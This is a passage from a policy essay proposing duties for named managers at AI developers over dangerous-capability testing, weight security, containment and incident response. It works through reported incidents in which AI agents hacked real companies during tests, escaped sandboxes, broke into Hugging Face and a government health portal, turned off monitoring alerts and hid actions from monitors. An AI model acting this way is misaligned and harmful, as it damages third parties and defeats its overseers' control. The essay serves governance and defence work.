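On 5 August, Meta disclosed a similar breach of one organisation, also during a test by Irregular. Google's case became public in September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, and that Google said the model stopped each time before doing further damage. Irregular says it told all the affected developers about the problem in late July. Google saw no need to announce the incident because it believed its safety checks had worked.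 Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the few AI labs with no disclosed security lapse. An executive deciding on release should know that a model got into real systems during a test, whether or not the company tells the public, because the incident is evidence of both the model's ability and its behaviour.

Ordinary checks can easily miss such events, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random tenth of these runs would have had about a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six. The reviewer would then have had to recognise the problem, which is difficult in a record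 full of attacks that the model was supposed to make. Software that monitors every run and can halt it is a better safeguard than sampling, provided that it can distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones.

The August post also revises the earlier explanation. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In August, it still blamed poor operational security but also identified two faults in the models' behaviour, including a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company was right to correct its account, and a manager who reports on a test should have a duty to correct the report if the explanation changes.

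The manager responsible for assessments should therefore be accountable for the safety of the tests as well as their results, although the two can conflict. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Someone has to decide when the extra realism is worth the danger. In August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta who could authorise running a model with weaker cyber safeguards, and whether its evaluation teams had followed internal approval procedures. A statement of responsibilities would have answered the first question.

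### Who answers for an outsourced test

Meta, Anthropic and Irregular described their responsibility differently. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic acknowledged that both sides could have prevented the incidents and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Irregular attributed the main problem to human oversight. Its engineers had invented a company for one test scenario without realising that the name matched a real website, and several customers used that scenario. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Irregular's account did not give the total number of incidents, and security experts complained that it left key questions open.

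These accounts are compatible, and a court could divide the cost of the damage between the companies. But a personal duty should stay with the developer's manager. Irregular does not build frontier models, so rules for the managers of frontier AI developers would not cover its staff. If the duty moved to the contractor along with the work, nobody would hold it. Similarly, when certain firms outsource internal audit, the FCA keeps a senior manager responsible for supervising and managing the outside auditors' work.

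A manager who answers for a mistake inside another company's test environment would only have to show that she had taken reasonable steps, so the responsibility is less harsh than it may seem. A supervisor could ask whether anyone had confirmed that the environment was sealed, whether the two companies had agreed in writing what the model could attack, and whether anyone was monitoring the test. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to such practices, including checking the isolation before each evaluation. Testers are also asked to confirm that the task is solvable, because a model that cannot complete its task as intended is more likely to look for another way.

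She should also be responsible for the timetable. Irregular says its tests typically involve thousands of simulations with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Three days leaves little time to check a complicated set-up, although the figure is not directly comparable with the Code's 20 business days, which also cover designing the tests and analysing the results. Irregular does not say who sets these deadlines, but a developer that wants to launch a model has an interest in keeping them short.

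The danger is greater when several developers rely on the same contractor. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as trusted by the top AI labs, and that trust may have led each customer to assume that the others had examined Irregular's work closely. One bad scenario then affected several of them. A manager should not be able to rely on a contractor's reputation instead of checking its work.

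Supervising a contractor can threaten the independence that an outside test's value depends on. The manager should therefore control the conditions in which outsiders handle the model, but not their conclusions. She has less control over those conditions when the tester is a government body. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, for which it had deliberately provided internet access. A developer cannot manage a public body's laboratory, but it can usually decide which version of the model to supply and ask for safeguards in return.

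### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration, not taken from any law or company policy. It would work alongside the specimen release duty.

1. The holder decides which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, manages the tests, judges whether a model has reached a capability level on the regulator's list, and reports the results.
2. The duty covers unfinished and unreleased models, and tests that outsiders run for the company.
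3. The holder must assess a model at the stages of training that the regulator sets, before any step that needs approval under the release duty, and whenever new tools or methods could draw out more of its ability.
4. She must fix the scoring rules before a test begins, and must try to draw out at least as much ability as people misusing the model could.
5. Her report must identify the version, tools and safeguards that the evidence covers, and must include what could make the results wrong and any disagreement among the testers. The release decision-maker and the regulator must receive it at least five working days before the decision.
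6. If she cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability level, the company must treat it as having done so. The release decision-maker may treat a model as more dangerous than the holder judges it to be, but not as less.
7. No test with reduced safeguards may begin until the holder has approved it in writing and someone who did not build the test environment has confirmed that its barriers work. The holder must have every run monitored live, and may stop any test.
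8. She remains responsible for supervising a test that a contractor runs. The contract must let the contractor send its findings to the regulator without the company's consent.
9. If later evidence contradicts a report, she must correct it within five working days and explain the error. The error is not itself a breach if she took reasonable steps to avoid it.
10. The holder may not manage research or product, or decide on release. The duty does not include protecting model weights, building the company's general containment systems or reporting serious incidents. The responsibilities map must name the managers who hold those duties.

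Paragraph 6 gives a very cautious holder considerable power, since she could place almost any model in a dangerous category. That alone would not block a release, because the release decision-maker could still find the remaining risks acceptable with suitable safeguards. Paragraph 4 may be harder to enforce, because nobody knows exactly how much ability a determined group could draw out of a new model. The regulator would have to update its guidance as methods for doing so improved.

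## Security of model weights and of running models

Approvals and test results govern a model only while the developer controls it. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's approval, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

Many safeguards work only at the developer's own service, where staff can filter requests and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could ban accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that might support biological weapons development partly because the models run on a system it oversees. A developer cannot ban someone who is running a stolen copy. Other safeguards are part of the weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train those refusals away. Help Net Security's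 *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance on openly published models in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that retraining or compressing a model can weaken its protections without making it worse at its tasks. A company that publishes weights accepts this risk when it decides to release them, but it has no such choice when they are stolen.

An intruder could also alter the weights without stealing them. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. Ordinary capability tests could easily miss such a change. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a company check that a file is the one its developer produced. A duty to protect weights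 should therefore cover tampering as well as theft.

### What the holder has to secure

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company to protect its models, and the physical infrastructure they run on, until it publishes or securely deletes the weights. The company must first set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to resist, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The goal must also reflect the capabilities the company expects the model to have, which matters because thieves can steal a model before it is finished and fully tested.

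An appendix lists the protective measures. A company may replace many of them with alternatives that achieve the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office.

| Area | Measures in the Code | What a personal duty must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | A register of every device and location that stores weights, encryption, and alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | Who can order staff to delete a copy |
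| Access | Explicit permission for each person and program, with a review at least every six months | Who can refuse a researcher |
| Insiders | Background checks, training, and sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out | Whether the holder answers for models as well as staff |
| Buildings | Entry for necessary personnel only, and regular inspections | Who inspects a data centre that another company owns |
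| Testing | Simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and tests of staff integrity | Who chooses the testers and confirms the repairs |

The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the systems that use the weights. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and those systems can send out at most one megabyte a second. A thief would need more than 11 days to copy the weights, which gives the security team time to notice.

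The appendix has no separate provision for copies of the weights held by cloud providers and business partners. The register covers them, since it includes "all devices and locations", but it only records where they are. A developer's security chief cannot manage another company's data centre, but she can refuse to send weights there, keep control of the encryption keys, and insist on a contract that allows inspections. She should answer for those choices, as the manager of capability assessments would for choosing and supervising a contractor.

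The Code calls for outside security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company is normally the first to judge its own expertise. A confident company with a mediocre security team could therefore decide that it doesn't need one. A prescribed responsibility should make the review compulsory.

Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption makes sense for protections against theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. Lower capability is a poor reason to exempt a model from the sandboxes in the same appendix, because a less capable model can still damage the systems it runs on. Other parts of the Code may cover this risk, but a drafter who copies the exemption should apply it only to protections against theft.

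### RAND's five security levels

A duty to resist "expected" attackers needs an agreed way to rank them. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues supplied one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND. Irregular, a testing contractor whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in a summary of the same title that the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. The report then defines five security levels. The Code recognises these levels indirectly, by citing the report as guidance that companies can compare their measures with.

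*Security*, a talk on protecting weights in data centres, describes three of the security levels. A company at level 1 can at best keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to keep out criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant for a company that is a state's priority target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines level 5 more cautiously, as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions. "Plausibly" is sensible because nobody can show in advance that a data centre would survive such an attack.

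The levels let a drafter replace a vague promise of good security with something a supervisor can check. The regulator can link each capability level to a security level, and the manager then has to show that the corresponding controls are in place. But the top level, level 5, is still a goal, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. If a regulator demanded level 5 for every frontier model now, a manager who took the duty literally might have to stop all training.

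Weights also suit such a duty better than a developer's other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that research know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. The company can keep a register of files but not of ideas, so the duty to protect weights should not also cover everything the researchers know.

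### Where OpenAI stands, and what attackers have taken

OpenAI listed access controls, hardened infrastructure and programmes to detect insider threats in a December 2025 post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that its research systems needed stronger security. On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in which it announced stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models, and fewer standing privileges, meaning permissions that stay open when nobody is using them. It applied its strictest requirements to GPT-6 Astra and to all cyber-related work.

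The August post gives no RAND level and does not specify which attackers the new controls should defeat. There may be good reasons to keep this information from attackers, but those reasons do not apply to a confidential statement to a regulator.

Some reported crime involves access to models, which is easier to reverse than the theft of weights. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays the Financial Times, describes underground markets where criminals sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. Other groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models at the victim's expense. The report adds that companies increasingly want customised models on their own servers, which will also attract attackers. If a developer supplies weights for such a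 server, its security chief has to consider the security of that copy too.

The risk from insiders is harder to assess from public reports. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder allegedly hidden in an executive conference room, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). The article does not connect this allegation with model weights. Public reports are also a poor guide to how often weights leak, because copying a file leaves the original in place and its owner may never notice.

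### Maintaining a programme or stopping a run

A company might word the duty as "to maintain the security programme". Its security chief could then fulfil the duty while researchers trained a dangerous model on machines the programme did not yet cover. The duty would require the chief to write policies, hire staff, buy tools and arrange tests, which is familiar work that a supervisor can easily check.

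Alternatively, the duty could be "to ensure that the company trains and stores no model below its required security level". Suppose a model needs level 3 when training begins, and tests halfway through show that it now needs level 4. The first wording lets the security chief add an upgrade to next year's plan, while the second requires her to upgrade the machines at once, move the model or stop the run. If she stops the run, the saved versions of the model remain on the same machines, so she also needs authority to move, lock or delete them.

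The second wording is better, but it depends on powers that a security chief may not have, since the head of research often controls the training computers and much of their budget. A security chief without the power to stop a run would be answering for the head of research's decisions.

Giving the security chief the power to stop a training run also gives the head of research a reason to fund better security, because refusing could mean losing the run. Under a programme duty, a head of research who refuses loses nothing until there is a theft.

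He has legitimate complaints too. Researchers constantly load, compare and modify models, and a day's wait for each permission would ruin much of their work. OpenAI acknowledged that its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A security chief also has more incentive to prevent thefts than delays, because people will blame her for a theft but hardly ever for a discovery that came six months late. Long delays can even make weights less safe. The speaker in *Security* says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops, and people who cannot get timely access to a secure system will be tempted to do so. The *SL5 Standard* accordingly calls for data-centre rules that are "productivity-optimised".

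The duty should therefore make the security chief responsible for giving researchers a secure way to work, as well as for refusing insecure ones. A deadline for answering access requests would partly achieve this. As with the other duties, she would only have to show that she had taken reasonable steps, even if a hostile state broke into the developer's systems.

### Keeping a model in

Conventional security keeps unauthorised people out of a company's systems, while containment restricts a running model to authorised systems and actions. Both depend on networks, permissions and monitoring, but a model that escapes its sandbox is already inside the company's systems, on a machine the company provided.

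OpenAI had such a failure on 20 September 2026, during a training run. An agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

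The first assumption was wrong and the second was largely right. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued for about another two and a half hours, and staff were confused about whether it should have stopped.

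It is unclear from the public accounts who was confused, so they do not prove that the fault lay in how OpenAI had divided responsibility. But such a fault could easily arise in an incident like this. A security team might treat a gap in address look-ups as a network error to repair in the morning, especially with no intruder involved. Researchers might see an agent trying too hard at a search task. Both views would be reasonable, and each team could assume that the other would stop the run.

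OpenAI's procedure for its most serious alerts, described in a post a month earlier, seems open to this problem. The system pages the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, "those teams are expected to pause the activity". The deadline and the rule that doubt leads to a pause are both excellent, but the post does not specify which team acts if the other two hesitate. It would be safer to give one named person on each shift the holder's authority to stop the run.

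After the incident, OpenAI stopped the run for good and then paused all training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes its findings that the agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and the company's own configuration mistakes. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after a pause that it counts as 11 days. It also said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

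OpenAI itself judged that the repairs were good enough, and it accepts that future models may find other gaps. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A manager should not be able to record a containment flaw as repaired until someone outside the team that repaired it has tried to exploit it again.

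### One duty or two

The main argument for a single duty is that stronger isolation, fewer standing privileges and tighter network rules hinder both a thief and a model trying to escape. OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face incident explained that in July its models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, which a human intruder might have found equally useful. The most alarming failure, a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, is both a theft and an escape. The Code deals with it under insider threats, alongside dishonest employees. If two managers held separate duties, each could plausibly claim that the other was responsible for such an event.

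Separate duties for securing weights and containing running models would allow for different skills. A security chief knows how criminals and foreign states behave, but may know little about why a model trained to finish tasks tries forbidden methods. Some containment failures don't involve a break-in. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI's agents weakened and turned off alerts in an internal monitoring system while doing two coding tasks. A conventional defence that checks only whether a user has permission could miss this. A security chief with both duties might also neglect containment, since boards have worried about theft for much longer. The combined job may also be too large.

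A single duty covering both problems is the better default, at least while companies are still working out the boundary between them. The security chief can hire people who understand models, but she cannot easily fix a gap between two executives who can each plausibly say it was the other's responsibility. A very large developer may still need to divide the duty. In that case, either holder should be able to stop a run, and the one responsible for containment should answer for every connection a running model could use, whoever maintains it. That person would then clearly be responsible for a gap in address look-ups, even if the network team had caused it.

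The power to stop a run must also cover the systems the run depends on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Such a shutdown can interrupt many projects unconnected to the problem, and a manager who had to negotiate with each project's team first would act too late.

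### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration, not taken from any law or company policy. Its time limits are placeholders, except for the 30 minutes in paragraph 5, which follow OpenAI's procedure. The clause assumes that the regulator has linked each capability level to a security level and to the attackers that security level must resist.

1. The holder ensures that the company trains, stores and runs every covered model at or above its required security level, and protects its weights from theft and tampering.
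2. The holder also ensures that each running model stays within the systems and actions the company has authorised, including during training and tests.
3. The duty covers every copy of the weights, including unfinished versions and copies that cloud providers, contractors and partners hold. The holder must keep a register of all copies and may order the deletion of any of them. The company's contracts must let her inspect the systems that hold them.
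4. The holder may raise a model's security level but not lower it. If a model reaches a higher level, she must within 24 hours upgrade its systems, move it, or stop the run and secure the saved versions.
5. The holder may stop any run, or any system that supports one, without anyone's consent. She must give one person on each shift the same authority. That person must stop a run if nobody can show within 30 minutes that a serious containment alert is false.
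6. After such a stop, the company may resume only when the holder has confirmed that the controls work and the release decision-maker has given a new approval.
7. The holder must answer each request for access to weights within two working days, with reasons for any refusal.
8. The company must give the holder the staff, money and computing power that the required controls need. She must record any request it refuses.
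9. Independent outsiders must test both security and containment at least once a year. The holder may not record a serious flaw as repaired until someone who did not repair it has tested it again.
10. The company may divide this duty only between weight security and containment. Either holder may then stop a run, and the holder responsible for containment answers for every connection that a running model could use.
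11. The duty does not include deciding whether to publish weights, judging a model's capabilities, approving tests with reduced safeguards or reporting serious incidents. The responsibilities map must name the managers who hold those duties.

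## Incident response

Stopping a model prevents further harm, but the developer still has to find out what the model has already done, warn anyone affected and report to the authorities. A company can stop a model within minutes and then take weeks over these other tasks. If a manager's duty were only to "manage incident response", she could claim to have performed it because the model was stopped quickly.

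### Seven steps and who should hold them

A serious incident is an event involving a model that caused or led to harm the rules require the developer to report. The response has seven steps. In the table, the incident manager is the named manager who would hold the new duty, and the reviewer is someone who had no part in the events.

| Step | What it involves | Suitable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing that a model has done something wrong, or hearing it from an outsider | Security chief, who runs the monitoring |
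| Classify | Deciding how serious the event is and who needs to know | Incident manager |
| Stop | Halting every copy of the model involved and closing its routes out | Security chief or the person on shift; release decision-maker for a released model |
| Tell those harmed | Giving victims what they need to protect themselves | Incident manager |
| Notify authorities | Sending reports on time and correcting them | Incident manager |
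| Find the cause | Explaining the technical fault and the company's own mistakes | Engineers for the fault; reviewer for the mistakes |
| Confirm the repairs | Checking that the company made the changes and that they work | Reviewer |

The duty to classify incidents needs the most careful wording because the later steps depend on it. An engineer who logs an event as a test fault has in effect decided that nobody will warn the victim. Such mistakes are easy to make with AI agents because their behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concedes. After news broke that its agents had taken over a German wiki, OpenAI also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. While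 there is no such standard, the incident manager should treat a doubtful event as serious until someone shows that it is not.

After a company stops the model, reporting to authorities and telling victims are easy to confuse. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* deals with reports to authorities and does not require a company to tell victims. But victims can change their passwords and fix the vulnerability the model used, which an authority usually cannot do for them. A prescribed responsibility should therefore include telling victims as a separate task with its own deadline.

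### The reporting deadlines

The EU Code, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act all set deadlines for a first report.

| Rule | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
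| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident covered by the act | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines are easier to meet than they look because the first report can be incomplete. Under the Code, it covers the dates, the harm, the known chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company can note what it does not yet know and submit its root cause analysis later. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

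Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. Nobody outside the company has to agree that the measures work, so a company could end the four-weekly updates by adopting inadequate ones. This is a good reason to have the reviewer confirm the measures before the updates stop.

Under the Code, companies should take near misses into account when they assess risk, but there is no deadline for an initial report. An agent that escapes its test environment and harms nobody may be the best warning the company will get, so the incident manager should classify near misses too, even if she reports them only in batches.

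California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases such a risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the German wiki. That claim does not account for SB 53, but the act might well not have applied, because its definition excludes many break-ins that injure nobody.

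### When a company "becomes aware"

The Code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California's run from when the developer discovers the incident. A company knows things only through its staff, so the rule has to specify whose knowledge counts.

If the reporting deadline starts running when any engineer learns of an incident, it could pass before anyone who can send a report has heard of the incident. If it starts only when the incident manager learns of it, her colleagues can postpone the deadline by not telling her. She would also have a reason not to ask, as senior bankers once did.

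A better rule would require staff to tell the named manager within hours and would treat her as knowing anything an employee or contractor had recorded more than a day earlier. An automated alert should not start the clock by itself, since many alerts are false. But somebody should have to review each serious alert by a fixed time, or the company could delay the clock by leaving alerts unread.

Such a rule would also let a regulator check whether a report was late. According to Fortune, the European Commission confirmed it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki but would not say when. Even with that date, nobody could tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline without knowing when it became aware of the incident.

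### Hugging Face, May to July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off. They had guessed that the site might hold solutions to their tasks. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The "software store" is an internal service that supplied the agents with approved software packages.

| Date | Event | Step concerned |
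|---|---|---|
| 26 May | By now, agents have reached the internet through the software store. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the store as a message board and some forbidden internet access | Classify |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to ExploitGym. They find that agents are using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Classify, stop |
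| 5 July | After the store fails, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of it, and take it offline | Detect, stop |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells the store's maker about the flaw | Tell those affected |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Confirm the repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Detect |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Detect |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | (Victim's own action) |
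| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | Detect |
| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | Stop |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compares evidence with Hugging Face and tells it of the probable link | Tell those harmed |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the link publicly | Tell the public |

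The most damaging delay was probably the one after 27 June. Responders had by then identified the message board and the test that was using it, and the first break-in was two weeks away. But when the store failed on 4 July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

If there had been an incident manager, the June finding would have had to go to her, and she would have had to give written reasons for letting the test continue. She might still have made the wrong decision, because agents exploring a network during a hacking test may have looked fairly ordinary, and OpenAI identifies the early signals as possible triggers only "with the benefit of hindsight". But the leaders would at least have known about the message board before they restarted the tests in July.

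Before the restart, OpenAI spent two days closing the route that the agents had used to gain administrator control and limiting the requests they could make to the store. Within a day of the restart, the agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the fault without establishing that the agents could no longer escape through the store. A reviewer who had to confirm the repair would have had reason to ask for a test of whether the agents could still escape before approving it.

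A third delay followed Hugging Face's disclosure. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*), though it knew the attacker was an autonomous AI agent (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day about OpenAI's own data, but found the link to its agents only after a separate alert two days later. When someone discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent, an incident manager should have to check whether her company's agents could have done it. Few companies run agents capable of such an attack, so the check would rarely be needed.

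OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected the events, and told the public a day later. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July. The step for stopping a model therefore has to include a search for other copies.

The definition of awareness also affects when the Code's five-day deadline for a first report falls. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July. If the loss of the software store on 5 July was itself a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

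### The Medicare portal, June to October 2026

The agency Services Australia runs a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI asked an internal model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays OpenAI's statement, the model found a way into non-public parts of the service, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

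The breach happened on 18 June UTC, early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found it while reviewing past activity after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to parliamentary documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This first delay, of up to 55 days, was a failure of detection, and it is the easier one to excuse because the review covered billions of runs.

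The second delay, another 29 days before OpenAI told the agency, is harder to excuse. At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message on the afternoon of 11 September. They began validating the flaw on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day, when they also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The Prime Minister's office heard about the flaw nine days after the email.

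The government caused some of this last delay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. But OpenAI had better channels than a public inbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister that month, and a company's policy team will often know whom to call. A duty to tell victims should therefore require the company to reach someone who can act and to confirm that they received the warning.

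On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough". OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself.

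Developers have sensible reasons to check facts before sending a warning, since a mistaken one wastes the recipient's time and publicity about an unrepaired flaw may help other attackers. A confidential warning that separates known facts from guesses would avoid most of these problems. The extra month did not produce a reliable notice anyway. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned this only afterwards. The incident manager should have to send a correction to everyone who received the original notice as soon as she learns that it was wrong.

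Kwon also told the hearing that he did not believe OpenAI had used AI to write the email. TRT Haber's *OpenAI, Avustralya hükümetine yapay zeka tarafından hacklediğini bildiren maili yapay zeka ile*, relaying Guardian Australia, later reported that the security and legal teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed and sent it. Using AI to draft a notice is not a serious fault if somebody checks the facts, but a named manager should sign the notice so that whoever approved it also answers questions about it.

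The scale of the problem also makes it impractical to finish each investigation before warning anyone. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025, and that the company now promises immediate notification and regular updates. To keep that promise, an incident manager would need enough staff and computing power for the search, and permission to send warnings before an investigation is finished.

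### Whether risk owners should run the response

Measure 8.1 of the Code places the response to serious incidents with the risk owners, such as the heads of research and product. They are often the right people to stop the damage because they know which agents are running and why, and can order engineers to halt them. An outsider would have to learn how the test worked before closing it, and a fast-moving agent could do more damage in that time.

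A head of research has a conflict of interest when deciding whether an event was serious. If he classifies it as minor, he can keep the test running, avoid a report to the regulator and spare his own team an investigation. Even if he is honest, he may find the harmless explanation more convincing because he approved the test. OpenAI attributes the June advice to on-call staff, and nothing public suggests that research interests influenced it. But if the head of research had made that decision, the Code's arrangement would have left him managing the response to its consequences.

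The evidence on how companies investigate themselves is mixed. OpenAI's technical report is fairly candid. It discloses the decision of 27 June and several warnings that outsiders could hardly have found, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the report to describe the company's failure to act on those warnings. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach on its own. Only the developer has complete records of what its agents did, so any useful investigation needs its cooperation.

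However, a company that investigates itself also chooses what outsiders may examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period covers how the agents collaborated, but not the June decision or the days after the attack, when OpenAI had not yet recognised its own part. OpenAI therefore kept the review of its staff's earlier and later decisions mostly to itself.

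OpenAI also used outside advisers retained by its lawyers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the attack. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers because this can keep the findings confidential in a later lawsuit. There is no sign that OpenAI hid anything this way, but a regulator should make sure it receives a report of the facts whatever the lawyers decide.

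The company should therefore separate the response from the review. Risk owners and engineers would stop the agents and find the technical fault, since they need to understand it to fix it. An incident manager from outside research and product would classify the event and send the warnings. A reviewer would then examine why the company let the event happen and how the incident manager performed. The head of internal audit could do the review with technical help, which would fit the assurance role in the Code.

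This arrangement would probably still meet the Code's presumption, as the risk owners would keep managing the technical response. It needs more senior people than a single duty would, and a small developer may have to hire an outside reviewer. The reviewer cannot wait for the response to end because, as the Code warns, people may lose or overwrite relevant information before the company knows about an incident. She should be able to order staff to preserve records from the first day, while leaving the responders free to act.

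Staff may hide mistakes from a reviewer whose findings could end a colleague's career. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps the company but does not protect the individual manager from sanctions. A regulator could reduce the temptation to hide mistakes by treating a late or misleading report more severely than an honest mistake that the manager reported promptly.

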